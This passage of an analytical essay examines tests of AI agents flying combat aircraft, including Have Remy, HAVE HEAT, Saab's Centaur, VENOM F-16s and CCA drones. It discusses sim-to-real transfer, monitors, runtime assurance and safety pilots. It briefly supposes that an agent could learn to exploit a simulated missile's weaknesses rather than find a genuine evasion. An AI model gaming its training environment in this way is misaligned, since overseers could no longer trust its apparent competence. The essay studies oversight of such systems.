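Wu told Aerospace America that the agents in Have Remy usually rolled the jet upside down and pulled, or weaved from side to side, as he expected. Sometimes they manoeuvred in ways that a fighter pilot wouldn't recognise as traditional missile evasion.

James Wang called one flight "extremely nauseating". To turn left, a pilot would bank left and pull, but the agent banked right and pushed the nose away, so the crew felt negative g and floated out of their seats. The turn then became a dive.

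Pushing instead of rolling and pulling may have made some sense. Pulling on the stick accelerates a jet towards its canopy, and pushing accelerates it towards its belly. If the jet is banked 45 degrees to the right, pushing takes it down and to the left. To go the same way by pulling, it would first have to roll 180 degrees. At a roll rate of 180 degrees a second, pushing saves one second, which could matter when a missile is approaching. Human pilots avoid pushing because people tolerate negative g badly, but an agent has no reason to avoid it unless its training penalises the manoeuvre.

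It is harder to say whether a pilot should trust such an agent more or less. One reason to trust it more is that software limited to pilots' habits would add little, and missile designers have presumably prepared for the standard evasions. Falco also beat Banger by attacking in a way that pilots' training rules forbid. But all the evidence that this turn works against a missile comes from simulation, and the flight showed only that a real F-16 can fly it. If the simulated missile has a weakness that real ones lack, the agent may have learned to exploit that weakness instead of finding a better evasion.

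A safety pilot also has to judge the manoeuvre while it is happening. If a pilot is 80% sure that an agent is sound, and expects a sound agent to do something bizarre on 5% of runs and a faulty one on 20%, then after one bizarre manoeuvre the pilot should be only 50% sure. This drop is correct even if the manoeuvre later turns out to be brilliant, because the pilot can't tell at the time. A pilot floating off the seat may also be slower to take over.

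Engineers can settle part of the doubt afterwards by checking whether the agent makes the same turn in the simulator from the same starting point. If it does, the turn is evidence of good transfer, even if it felt strange. Otherwise, something in the real jet made the agent behave in a way nobody had seen before. The students had watched the agents in the high-fidelity simulator, but the published accounts don't record whether this turn appeared there.

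Even a perfect match between simulation and flight wouldn't show that a behaviour is useful. Van Hamersveld and colleagues' drone wagged its rudder constantly in both. They considered whether this helped it judge distance, find a lost target again or slow down, but the evidence was against each explanation, and the purpose of the wagging is still unknown. When they replaced the network's rudder commands with those of an ordinary controller, the interception rate hardly changed.

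A pilot therefore has good reason to watch the agent more closely after an unfamiliar manoeuvre, at least in similar situations, until engineers have reproduced it. Trust in that manoeuvre should rise only when it also beats missile models the agent didn't train against. Trust in the agent's steady flying between missiles needn't change.

### Comparing a flight with its simulation

Lockheed Martin reports that the students gave feedback on "novel AI monitoring algorithms" that measure how well an agent reproduces its simulated performance in the real world. The company hasn't published how the algorithms work.

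The most direct method tests the simulator one moment at a time. Engineers take the jet's recorded state x and the agent's command u, have the simulator predict the next state, and compare that with what happened:

$$d_t = \big\lVert\, x_{t+1}^{\text{real}} - f_{\text{sim}}(x_t^{\text{real}}, u_t) \,\big\rVert.$$

This measures the gap in the aircraft model independently of the agent's skill. If d were large during hard rolls and small elsewhere, the developers would know which part of the simulator to fix.

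A comparison of whole manoeuvres includes the agent's reactions. Suppose engineers run the agent from the same starting point 1,000 times in the simulator, with small random variations, and it loses an average of 4,000 feet of altitude with a standard deviation of 300. If the real jet loses 5,200 feet, it is four standard deviations from the average and something is probably wrong. If the engineers instead use the wide ranges of variation from training, the standard deviation might be 1,000 feet, and the same flight would look unremarkable. Training with wide ranges helps an agent transfer, but almost any flight would fit a forecast made with them.

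Whole manoeuvres can also diverge for harmless reasons. In 2020 Lockheed Martin's team found that differences at the sixth decimal place could change who won a dogfight. Requiring identical flight paths would constantly trigger false alarms, so a monitor has to compare short stretches of flight or features such as peak g and lowest altitude.

The third level is the outcome. All the Have Remy participants who spoke to Aerospace America stressed that they weren't testing whether the agents could avoid every missile, since in some scenarios escape was impossible. That is sensible for an experiment on transfer, because if the simulator predicts a hit from some starting point and the agent is hit in flight from the same point, the prediction was right.

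However, outcomes have to be compared run by run. In a hypothetical set of 100 matched runs, an agent might escape in both settings 50 times, only in the simulator 10 times, only in flight 8 times and in neither 32 times. The escape rates would be nearly equal, at 60% in the simulator and 58% in flight, but the simulated outcome would differ from the flight outcome in 18 runs.

Lockheed Martin also says that its engineers could recreate the real behaviour in simulation afterwards, which it calls "real-to-sim transfer". This helps engineers fix bugs, because they can study a problem on the ground. But it is weaker evidence of a good simulator than a correct forecast, because a simulator with enough adjustable properties can be made to match almost any flight once the result is known. The adjusted simulator should therefore be tested on whether it predicts the next flight.

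### How robust the transfer was

Lockheed Martin concluded that the flights demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer". The claim is plausible because the agents flew a real jet through hard manoeuvres more than 100 times, mostly did what the crews expected, and apparently never forced a pilot to intervene. Wu and James Wang, who work for the Air Force rather than Lockheed Martin, agreed that the method had worked.

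None of this measures the gap between simulation and flight. Lockheed Martin has not released the differences between predicted and actual flight paths, the escape rates in simulation or in flight, or the number of failures, although its monitors must have produced such figures. "No pilot intervention" is also hard to interpret, because the crew took over at the end of every run, including any that ended because the agent had exceeded a safety limit. Such a run could count as a failure of transfer or as a routine end, and nobody has published how many there were.

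The word "robust" suggests that transfer held up as conditions changed, but the flights took place in one unusual aircraft, at one base, over one season. The 100 test points would support the word fairly well if they covered a good spread of speeds, altitudes and missile directions, but the public accounts don't give the spread. The accounts also don't support a low failure rate for any one agent. By the calculation applied to ACE's 21 flights, an agent with 20 clean runs could still have a failure rate of about 14%.

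The agents may not have stayed the same for 20 runs. The Aviationist found it unclear whether the team had repeatedly retrained them between flights or gone straight from training to flight. Autonomy Global reports that engineers updated the software almost overnight after each batch of flights, so the later test points probably used different software from the earlier ones, as in ACE.

Lockheed Martin was assessing its own product, and hopes to use the method on drones it wants to sell. The students' opinions are better evidence, but they had helped to design the scenario and shape the training. Sanchez said that the pilots' feedback was "overwhelmingly positive", largely because they had been involved from the start. In Lee and See's terms, involvement gives pilots some knowledge of the process behind an agent, which is a better basis for trust than results alone. Involvement can also make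 people fond of what they have built. Squadron pilots who had no part in the project would provide a better test of whether the agents earn trust.

Previous teams on the X-62A had less influence over what they tested. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* describes a build-up to flight in which the agent's inputs, commands, task and training method were fixed in advance. James Wang thinks the standards that Have Remy set for training and evaluating agents will outlast it, and he expects them to help DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme. DARPA (2026) reports that the programme was testing an agent on a modified standard F-16 by July 2026.

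### A racing drone with a measured gap

Researchers had already measured the gap between simulation and flight on a much smaller aircraft. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained a network called Swift to fly a quadcopter through a course of seven gates. Using only the drone's own camera and motion sensors, Swift raced three human champions.

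They first trained the network in simulation for 50 minutes. Then they flew it on the real course, in a room where an external camera system recorded the drone's exact position. Three runs, about 50 seconds of flying, gave them two sets of errors. One was the difference between the acceleration that the simulator predicted and the acceleration that the drone experienced:

$$a_{\text{res}} = a_{\text{real}} - a_{\text{sim}}.$$

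The other error was the difference between the drone's actual position and the position estimated from its sensors. The acceleration errors were largely the same whenever the drone repeated a maneuver, so the team could add them to the simulator as a correction. The sensor errors were more random, so the team added a model that generated new errors with the same pattern. They then trained the network further in the corrected simulator.

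Swift won 15 of 25 races. Kaufmann and colleagues reported that it lost four races by hitting its opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower. It hit opponents because it had no information about where the other drone was.

Swift's developers also tested domain randomisation, though only in simulation. A network trained this way finished the course with perfect sensing and simple dynamics. With realistic sensor errors or more accurate aerodynamics, it couldn't complete a single lap, while Swift could. The developers acknowledge that the comparison was somewhat unfair because only Swift had learned from real flights. The other methods did better when they were also given the measured sensor errors, but only Swift finished reliably. This is one task and one choice of randomisation ranges, so it doesn't show that randomisation fails in general. It does show that 50 seconds of measurements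 can help more than randomising over a wide range of guessed values.

A second round of measuring and retraining changed Swift's lap time by only about 0.02 seconds, which suggests that the first correction had captured most of what could be learned this way.

The X-62A's engineers could do much of the same. A fighter can record its own acceleration without external cameras, and the flights of December 2022 alone produced 17 hours of data. The job is bigger, though, because a fighter's behaviour changes with speed, altitude, fuel and weapons, while Swift flew the same 75-metre lap repeatedly. Swift also depended on the course looking the same as it had in training, and engineers can't count on an opponent to behave as it did in training.

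A published outdoor test of fixed-wing aircraft has since produced much less impressive results. Van Hamersveld and colleagues flew a drone that weighs about 3 kilograms and finds its target with a single camera. Its network moves the control surfaces and throttle directly. They reported every attempt, starting with those against virtual targets that software drew onto the camera image.

| Target | Attempts | Interceptions | 95% range for the true rate |
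| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stationary, virtual | 6 | 5 | 36–100% |
| Moving, virtual | 8 | 4 | 16–84% |
| Real aircraft, manoeuvring | 6 | 3 | 12–88% |

In simulated fights of medium difficulty, the network intercepted 83% of targets when chasing from behind, 58% head-on and 47% when approaching at 45 degrees. The result against real aircraft is compatible with all three figures, so six attempts are too few to tell whether performance dropped between simulation and flight. Success was also defined slightly differently in flight. The simulator required the drone to come within 3 metres, but the human pilots broke off the real attacks to avoid a collision. Estimates from the video put the distances at about 3, 6 and 8 metres, though two of the passes were probably closer.

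In one failed attempt, the drone chased a bird or a distant aircraft that its operators had also mistaken for the target. The training simulator had never included false targets. In two attempts against the moving virtual target, the drone steered away, probably because its estimate of the target's position was far outside the range seen in training. Both kinds of failure were failures of sensing, which Have Remy's simulated missile left out. The X-62A first flew intercepts using live sensor data in 2026, and Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reported 27 of them.

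## Live sensors and a fleet of test aircraft, 2025–2026

To make those 27 intercepts, the X-62A had to find its target by heat. Earlier agents on the same jet had easier information. In the 2023 dogfights, the opponent carried a pod that reported its position, and in Have Remy the missile was simulated. An agent that flies a real F-16 well can still fail with a real sensor, so live sensor data is a separate transfer problem.

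An agent trained on complete and exact positions has never received measurements like a real sensor's, which arrive late, contain errors and sometimes don't arrive at all. A neural network has a fixed number of inputs, so the software has to supply a value for the opponent's distance even when the sensor provides none. If it supplies zero, the agent may react as though the opponent were about to hit it. If it repeats the last value, an opponent that is closing fast will seem to stay at the same distance. Predicting where the opponent has gone is usually better, but the prediction soon becomes poor. An opponent that begins a 5 g turn just as the sensor loses it will be about 25 metres from the predicted position after one second and about 600 metres after five.

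### What an infrared sensor can't measure

An infrared search and track sensor detects heat and sends out no signal that an enemy could notice. It measures direction well but, on its own, it doesn't measure distance. Tracking software can estimate the distance from how the direction changes as the jet moves. If the jet moves a distance b sideways, the direction to a stationary target at range r changes by about b/r radians. An error δθ in that change then produces a range error of about

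$$\delta r \approx \frac{r^2\,\delta\theta}{b}.$$

If b is 1 kilometre and the error is 0.1 degrees, the estimate is off by about 0.7 kilometres for a target 20 kilometres away and 2.8 kilometres for one 40 kilometres away.

Estimating distance from direction alone is harder when the target moves. If both jets fly straight at constant speed, targets at quite different distances and speeds can produce exactly the same sequence of directions. The software can distinguish them only if the jet with the sensor turns or changes speed, or if another source supplies the distance. Turning may therefore be worthwhile just to locate the opponent. An agent trained on exact positions has no reason to learn this. It may also have learned to turn away from its opponent whenever that was convenient, because the simulator kept supplying the opponent's position.

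Developers can train the agent with a simulated sensor that has realistic errors and gaps, and give the network the sensor's recent measurements as well as the latest one. But the agent's performance then depends on how good both the simulated sensor and the simulated aircraft are.

### Search's criticism and the Tunnel experiments

In his 2025 paper, Search listed what the X-62A's tests had left out: real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents and any mission other than air-to-air combat. The point about sensors was fair, but the one about uncooperative opponents is less clear-cut, since the human pilot in the 2023 dogfights was presumably trying to win, even though the pod revealed the jet's position.

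Search notes that real sensors could send an aircraft's computer megabits of data every second. Somebody has to decide how to reduce this data to a form an agent can use. The software that does so can also fail, so evaluators have to test it along with the agent.

The paper's main contribution is Tunnel, an open-source training program of fewer than 300 lines. In the basic version, a simulated F-16 has to fly about 1.5 nautical miles down a corridor four wingspans wide, using measurements of the distance to the walls. Agents trained by reinforcement learning reached the end only sometimes, and they did worse when they received the aircraft's speed and attitude as well as the sensor readings. An agent that learned by copying an autopilot reached the end reliably.

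A second version came closer to combat. The aircraft had to reach a safe area without entering the range of enemy missiles, using a map of missile sites that could be out of date. A conventional autopilot flew the aircraft. When the map was right, the aircraft reached the safe area reliably. When the map was wrong and the aircraft's sensor did not detect the change, it sometimes flew into a missile's range. The autopilot flew just as well in both cases, so the failures came from the worse information.

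These were small experiments, and their sensors didn't represent any real equipment. The second version took less than a week to build, and that speed was partly the aim. F-16 sensors vary between models, and often between production blocks of the same model, and software updates change them further. Search therefore calls a rigid attempt to replicate their detection performance "a losing strategy" and argues that researchers should be able to change the training environment within days.

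That seems right for training, because an agent that has practised with many rough sensor models has a fair chance of working well with a real sensor. It is less helpful for approving a flight, because an evaluator needs a forecast for the particular sensor to notice when it is working incorrectly, and a rough model can't provide one.

### Centaur on the Gripen E

The Swedish manufacturer Saab flew an agent against a real aircraft using live sensor data ten months before HAVE HEAT, the Air Force's X-62A intercept tests. The agent, Centaur, was made by the German company Helsing for combat beyond visual range. According to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025), Centaur made its first three flights on a Gripen E fighter between 28 May and 3 June 2025. On the third, it faced a piloted Gripen D. Breaking Defense, citing a Saab statement, confirms that the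 team used sensor data to track the Gripen D. Centaur manoeuvred the Gripen E and signalled to its pilot when to fire simulated missiles.

Accounts of the first two flights differ. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* reports that they took place "via a simulator" and that a pilot followed the agent's commands on the third. But in Jennings's *Saab, Helsing progress Project Beyond to equip Gripen E with AI*, a Saab manager says that a Gripen E took off with the agent aboard on 28 May. Saab's press release, in Joint Forces News' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (2025), also counts three flights and states that the jet "gave control to Centaur". Helsing's version, in Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter*, likewise states that Centaur had control.

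Most likely the first two were real flights against simulated targets, and the agent controlled the jet directly on all three. Direct control matters because a human relaying the agent's commands could have hidden its mistakes, as in the L-29 experiments.

An airborne early warning aircraft, in effect a flying radar station, sent both sides additional targeting data. In some runs the testers switched off the command-and-control data to see how robust the agent was. This was a good test because it reduced the agent's information while keeping the agent, the jet and the opponent the same. If, for example, Centaur had won eight fights in ten with the data and four in ten without it, Saab would have learned how much the agent depended on the data.

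Saab and Helsing didn't publish any such figures, or a comparison between the flights and the simulator. Marcus Wandt, a test pilot and Saab's chief innovation officer, said it was "not a given" that a pilot would beat an opponent supported by AI. Antoine Bordes of Helsing said Centaur had gained about 50 pilot years of experience in a few hours. That experience came from simulation, so Centaur couldn't have learned anything about real sensors that the simulator didn't contain.

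Unlike the X-62A, the Gripen E is a production fighter. Saab stressed that it hadn't needed an experimental aircraft, and the work before the first flight had taken only six months. The third flight is therefore decent evidence that a team can quickly connect an agent to a standard fighter's sensors. But it was one flight, and without scores it provides almost no evidence of how good the agent was.

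### HAVE HEAT

The Air Force flew the HAVE HEAT tests from Edwards in April 2026 and announced them on 4 August. The X-62A carried a Legion Pod, Lockheed Martin's infrared sensor, and the target was a T-38 jet trainer. Previous tests had "relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs", according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). An Edwards spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this time the AI also locked onto the target by itself.

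The number of intercepts comes from Lockheed Martin, which made both the agent and the pod. The Air Force's account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, doesn't give a number.

Lockheed Martin describes an intercept only as the agent flying the jet into "a tactical intercept position". Fighters intercept other aircraft to identify, follow or attack them, and each purpose requires a different distance and angle. The company doesn't say what distance or angle was required, how far away the T-38 was at the start, or whether its pilot tried to escape. The 27 intercepts would be much less impressive if the T-38 flew straight and level, like the Zombie opponent of 2020, than if it turned hard whenever the X-62A got close.

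Nobody has disclosed any failed attempts or the total number of attempts. The announcement would be accurate whether the agent tried 27 times and never failed or tried 40 times and succeeded about two thirds of the time. An evaluator can estimate a rough success rate from Van Hamersveld and colleagues' six drone attempts against real aircraft, because they reported every one, but not from HAVE HEAT's larger sample.

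Even if all 27 intercepts had succeeded, the calculation applied earlier to ACE's flights would give a 95% upper bound of about 10.5% on the failure rate. Intercepts on the same flight may not be independent, and counting the eight flights instead would raise the bound to 31%. For comparison, Search cites Air Force Test Center guidance that classes a likelihood of one in ten as high and one in 10,000 as medium. These bounds show that the test was far from establishing that an agent can be relied on to find its target. They don't mean that the flights were dangerous, because a failed intercept normally just wastes a run.

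It also isn't clear how much of the sensing the agent did. Lockheed Martin says the pod "tracks" the T-38 and feeds data to the agent. Conventional software probably turned the infrared image into an estimate of the target's position, which the agent then used. This arrangement makes transfer to real flight easier, as does having conventional flight controls carry out the agent's commands. But the agent might then have had no way to recognise that the tracking software was following the wrong object. The drone that chased a bird shows that this can happen, but a test with a single expected target in controlled airspace offers little opportunity for such an error.

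HAVE HEAT still filled a gap in the evidence. It required an agent on a full-size fighter to act on measurements from its own sensor, while the agent's manoeuvres affected what the sensor could detect next. Flights using a data link could not have tested this. Lockheed Martin and the Test Pilot School integrated the agent and finished the ground tests in three months, so repeating the test with a less cooperative target should be feasible.

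### HAVE HOLIDAYS

In the same month, the school used the X-62A for a second set of tests, HAVE HOLIDAYS. Kohler lists an agent from an outside developer, stricter safety rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits its users set, and a new computer chip for processing sensor data.

More detail comes from InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on an October statement by the test wing at Edwards. It lists four parts:

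- HAVE BALLDROP put the outside developer's agent on the jet. The agent came from xFACTOR, a programme of the Air Force Research Laboratory.
- HAVE DREIDEL tested software from 3Laws Robotics that is meant to stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding its operator's limits.
- HAVE THANKS tried out BirdBox, an open software platform that helps sensors recognise targets.
- HAVE SANTA added IBM's NorthPole chip, which ran a Lockheed Martin simulation to calculate many flight paths at once.

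EpiSci, PhysicsAI and Shield AI all had agents on the X-62A in December 2022, so InternetUA's claim that the agent in HAVE BALLDROP was the jet's first from outside the traditional prime contractors can't be right as worded. Perhaps it was the first to use the jet's new open computer system. That would be useful, because the Air Force can compare agents fairly only if every developer can connect one to the same aircraft.

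For assessing safety, the new constraints matter more than the agent. The monitor that flew on the X-62A in September 2024 had restrained only a human pilot, and a learned agent may produce command sequences no pilot would think of. DefenseScoop reports that the school used the outside agent to evaluate the new constraints, so the two presumably flew together. But InternetUA lists them as separate tests, and Kohler's wording fits either version.

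If the rules did supervise the agent, a log of how often they intervened would again be useful, partly because flights in which a rule never intervened hardly test that rule. Neither the Air Force nor the press reports give any results.

### The VENOM F-16s

The X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind, which limits how much it can be flown. The VENOM programme converts standard F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The last of these F-16s arrived on 1 April 2025, when three others were already in the workshop (King, 2025, *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*).

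Each jet gets a VENOM Autonomy Kit, which connects an agent to the flight controls and the mission systems, including sensors. DARPA reports that the kit leaves the aircraft's core software unchanged and that the pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch. The jets also get an auto-throttle, which lets the agent control the engine and therefore the jet's speed. MilitarySpot's *Autonomous F-16 program advances* reports that the agents had been fighting in simulation since 2024, at first one against one and later two against two, within and beyond visual range.

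*Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) describes flights in June 2026 that checked whether the aircraft worked properly with its new equipment. About a month later, an agent controlled a jet in the air while a pilot monitored it from the cockpit. This cautious build-up is normal. If something had gone wrong in July, the June flights would have made it easier to tell whether the agent or the modified aircraft was the cause.

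The announcements don't describe what the agent did once it had control, and they mention no manoeuvres, opponents, sensor data or results. DARPA's claim that the Air Force and DARPA "automated flight controls and sensors" is about the equipment, and the agent may have flown nothing harder than gentle turns. So far, the public evidence shows that an agent can control a standard F-16, but not that it can fight in one.

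These jets also have different safeguards from the X-62A, where evaluators could approve unproven agents because its safety trips had been catching bad controls for decades. VENOM's announcements mention the switch, but it works only if the pilot notices a problem and reacts in time. A standard F-16's flight control computer also blocks commands that would exceed certain limits. Keeping the core software suggests that the kit sends the agent's commands through that computer, in which case the agent can't easily bypass those limits. Auto-GCAS should also help near the ground, provided the converted jets have it and the kit lets it override the agent. Neither the computer's limits nor Auto-GCAS would stop the jet from hitting another aircraft.

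A VENOM test pilot may have to supervise the agent alone. Air Force Materiel Command's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* opens with a "solo" test pilot taxiing out. If pilots also fly alone when the agent has control, one person has to run the test, watch the instruments and decide when to take over, work that two people can share on the X-62A. It would be reasonable to require more evidence about an agent before it flies with a solo pilot than before the same flight in the X-62A.

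A fleet can collect evidence much faster than ACE did. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 flights without a failure. Four jets that each flew twice a week could complete them in about seven years, instead of more than a century at ACE's pace. But the agent would have to stay unchanged for all seven years, and DARPA wants the fleet for rapid development.

### AIR and combat at longer range

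DARPA plans to use the VENOM jets for Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), the programme that follows ACE. AIR concerns combat beyond visual range between groups of aircraft and is supposed to lead to pilots commanding teams of uncrewed jets. Search describes its agents as having to deal with partial information, uncertainty and changing conditions.

Almost all of an agent's information in a long-range fight comes through sensors and data links, so it depends on the sensor models used in its training far more than a dogfighting agent does. The result of a fight is also harder to check. In a practice dogfight, testers can see from the recorded positions whether one jet was pointing its nose at the other. A long-range missile may take a minute or more to arrive, and the target can turn, jam it or run away in that time. Nobody will fire a live missile at a crewed jet, so even a test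 with real aircraft and sensors has to use a simulation to decide whether the missile would have hit. If the agent trained against the same missile model, the test can't expose an error in that model.

Fighting in teams adds new ways to fail. For instance, two agents in formation can both attack the same target or turn into each other's path. The simulations have covered two-against-two combat, but DARPA's July announcement describes flights by several aircraft together as still to come.

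DARPA still describes these problems as open. James Valpiani, who managed AIR until July 2026 and had earlier commanded the Test Pilot School, said that "many hard questions remain concerning the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI" in the confusion of modern warfare. His statement is somewhat more credible because he had overseen the 2023 dogfights and made it while announcing a success.

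His successor is Patrick Highland, whose experiment with nine pilots had left open whether their trust was appropriate. AIR will make that harder to judge, because a pilot commanding several jets can give each only a fraction of the attention that one dogfighting agent received. DARPA hasn't announced any measurements of pilots' trust on VENOM flights, and the published accounts of HAVE HEAT and Centaur don't include any.

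### From one aircraft or sensor to another

By the summer of 2026, agents had controlled an experimental F-16, a standard F-16 and a Gripen in the air. The tests covered different combinations of agent, sensors and aircraft, so together they don't establish that learned agents can fight with live sensors in ordinary fighters.

| Test | Aircraft | Source of the opponent's position | Opponent | Published result |
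| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACE dogfights, 2023 | X-62A | Data link | Crewed F-16 | No disconnections by safety pilots, score withheld |
| Centaur, third flight, 2025 | Gripen E | Own sensors and a surveillance aircraft | Crewed Gripen D | No scores |
| HAVE HEAT, 2026 | X-62A | Infrared pod | Crewed T-38 | 27 intercepts, number of attempts unknown |
| VENOM, 2026 | Standard F-16 | Not published | Not published | Agent controlled the jet |

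Even together, HAVE HEAT and the VENOM flights don't provide evidence that an agent could make the same intercepts in a standard F-16, because the aircraft and the sensor affect each other in ways that testing each alone would miss. For example, if the standard jet rolls a little more slowly than the X-62A does when imitating another aircraft, an agent that waits until the last moment to turn might keep the target in view in the X-62A but lose it in the standard jet, even though the sensor works equally well in both.

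Changing the sensor can be just as disruptive. In an example with invented but plausible errors, an infrared sensor and a radar watch a target 20 kilometres away. The infrared sensor is accurate to 0.05 degrees in direction, or about 17 metres at that range, but its distance estimate is off by 700 metres. The radar is off by 0.5 degrees in direction, or about 175 metres, but by only 30 metres in distance. An agent trained with the infrared sensor will learn to rely on direction and treat distance as a rough guide. If engineers then connect the radar and send its measurements in the same format, the agent will still rely on direction, even though the radar measures distance more accurately.

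This will soon be a practical question, because the X-62A is getting a radar, RTX's PhantomStrike. The 27 infrared intercepts are only weak evidence of how well an agent will perform with it. The Air Force's plans could make the change from infrared to radar even larger. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) describes an August 2024 request to industry in which the Air Force sought machine learning that would process the radar's raw data and control the sensor directly, including in ways a human operator couldn't. An agent that points its own radar also determines what it detects. Developers would then have to simulate how the radar responds to unusual commands that real radars may never have received.

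Some of the evidence carries over. The X-62A and the VENOM jets have nearly the same airframe, so what engineers learned about an F-16's motion in one should mostly hold in the other. The Legion Pod is a separate unit, so the measurements of its errors from HAVE HEAT would be useful if another jet carried it. Software can also report an estimate of uncertainty with each position. An agent trained to use both is more likely to cope with an unfamiliar sensor, as long as the uncertainty estimates are accurate.

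Engineers can also look for problems before an agent takes control of a new aircraft. A human flies the jet while the agent receives the live sensor data and calculates commands that the jet does not carry out. They then check for moments when the agent would have done something strange. This method misses errors that build up, because the human keeps bringing the jet back to situations that a human would choose. For example, if an agent would lose its target by turning too late, the test would not show the loss because the human is flying. The method is good for screening out bad agents, but it cannot replace flights in which the agent's own decisions determine what its sensors detect.

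Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program, expanding boundaries in flight testing of autonomy*, describes the X-62A as a development "sandbox" that complements VENOM's tests in more operational conditions. That division of work would suit a direct test of transfer. An unchanged agent could fly the same intercepts with the same pod, first in the X-62A and then in a VENOM jet, and the results could be compared with forecasts made beforehand for each aircraft. A large difference between the two tests would suggest that the aircraft was the cause, since little else would have changed. No such comparison appears to have been published.

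Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the X-62A's radar installation, ground tests and a few flights should be finished by the end of 2026, and that more elaborate tests should resume early in 2027. According to InternetUA, a research meeting at Edwards in August produced more than 30 proposals for flights in the 2027 and 2028 fiscal years, when the organisers had expected to choose three.

No X-62A flights since October 2026 appear to have been announced. That month, an F-22 pilot directed an uncrewed FQ-44 in flight, according to *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026). On 26 October, Shield AI's software flew several uncrewed Air Force jets in formation, according to *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026).

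## Aircraft with no pilot aboard, 2025–2026

The jets that Shield AI's software flew in formation in October 2026 have no cockpit. They are prototypes of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), drones that the Air Force wants to send into combat beside crewed fighters, at first mainly to carry extra air-to-air missiles. General Atomics makes the YFQ-42A Vengeance, and Anduril makes the YFQ-44A Fury. The Air Force wants at least 500 of these drones by 2032, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026).

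In the X-62A, a safety pilot could feel an odd manoeuvre begin, look out at the other jet and disconnect the agent. These drones have no one aboard, so evaluators have to rely on limits in the drone's software, a remote operator, airspace cleared of other traffic and the record of earlier tests.

### What replaces the safety pilot

Suppose an aircraft's automatic protections miss one dangerous command in 1,000, and a safety pilot fails to catch one in 100 of those. One dangerous command in 100,000 then gets past both. If a remote operator replaces the pilot and catches only half of what the automatic protections miss, one in 2,000 gets through, which is fifty times as many. To get back to one in 100,000, the automatic protections would have to miss only one dangerous command in 50,000.

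With no pilot aboard, evaluators can also reasonably accept more risk than they would in an X-62A, because a crash over empty desert kills nobody. That reasoning doesn't apply when the drone flies beside a crewed fighter.

A remote operator also has little time to prevent a collision. Imagine a drone flying 500 feet to one side of a fighter. It wrongly banks 45 degrees towards the fighter, which accelerates it sideways at about 1 g. If the operator makes it bank equally hard the other way after t seconds, the drone needs another t seconds to stop drifting. By then it has moved sideways by

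$$d = a\,t^2,$$

where a is the sideways acceleration. The drone uses up the 500 feet if t is 3.9 seconds, or 2.3 seconds if the mistake is a 3 g turn. In that time the data has to reach the operator, who must notice the problem and send a command, and the drone then has to roll. An attentive operator with a good link might manage it, but a fighter pilot who is also flying a jet and directing several drones probably wouldn't. The drone therefore needs its own runtime assurance, and that software needs to know where the fighter is. A friendly fighter can at least transmit its position, as the crewed F-16 did in 2023.

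Early tests still had people close by. Two crewed L-29s, the same type of trainer used in the Iowa trust experiments, followed the YFQ-44A on its first flight, as TWZ's *Anduril’s YFQ-44 Fury ‘Fighter’ Drone Has Flown (Updated)* shows. A chase pilot can radio the operator if the drone does something strange, but a radio warning takes longer than pressing a disconnect switch, and the chase crew must fly near an unproven aircraft.

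### From planned routes to tactics

The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing*, its flights were to help evaluate airworthiness, flight autonomy and mission systems. The YFQ-44A followed on 31 October, 556 days after Anduril began the design. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril’s CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously* reports that an Anduril executive called this pace faster than any recent major fighter programme.

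According to Shephard Media's *Anduril’s YFQ-44A successfully completes first flight test*, Anduril describes its operator as "on the loop" but not in it. This means a person supervises the drone but doesn't steer it. On its first flight, the drone followed a preplanned mission profile and handled its own flight controls and throttle, according to Army Recognition. Conventional autopilots can also follow a planned route, so the flight provides evidence about the aircraft and its basic controls, but hardly any about an agent that chooses manoeuvres in a fight.

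Breaking Defense reports that a parallel programme supplies the software that makes tactical decisions, with Shield AI and RTX among the developers. Particle.news' *Air Force CCA Program Enters Weapons Testing as F-22–Drone Teaming Advances* pairs the YFQ-42 with software from Collins, an RTX business, and the YFQ-44 with Shield AI's. Both companies' programs connect through a government-owned standard, so the Air Force should be able to change the software without buying a new aircraft. In February 2026 a YFQ-44A flew with two such programs, Anduril's Lattice and Shield AI's Hivemind, during a single flight, according to Anduril's *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software* (2026).

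Switching programs in the air is a good way to compare them because the aircraft and the weather stay the same, but each program gets only part of the flight time. If two programs split ten flight hours equally, evaluators have ten hours of evidence about the airframe but only five about each program.

It is harder to tell how much of this software is learned. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026) describes Hivemind as able to reroute around moving obstacles, carry out tactics with other aircraft and respond to unexpected conditions. A neural network, hand-written rules or a mixture of the two could do each of these jobs. Shield AI had a learned agent on the X-62A, but the drone's tactics don't necessarily come from a similar network.

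Evaluators need to know the mix, because engineers can read a hand-written rule but mostly have to sample the behaviour of a learned tactic.

### The crash in April 2026

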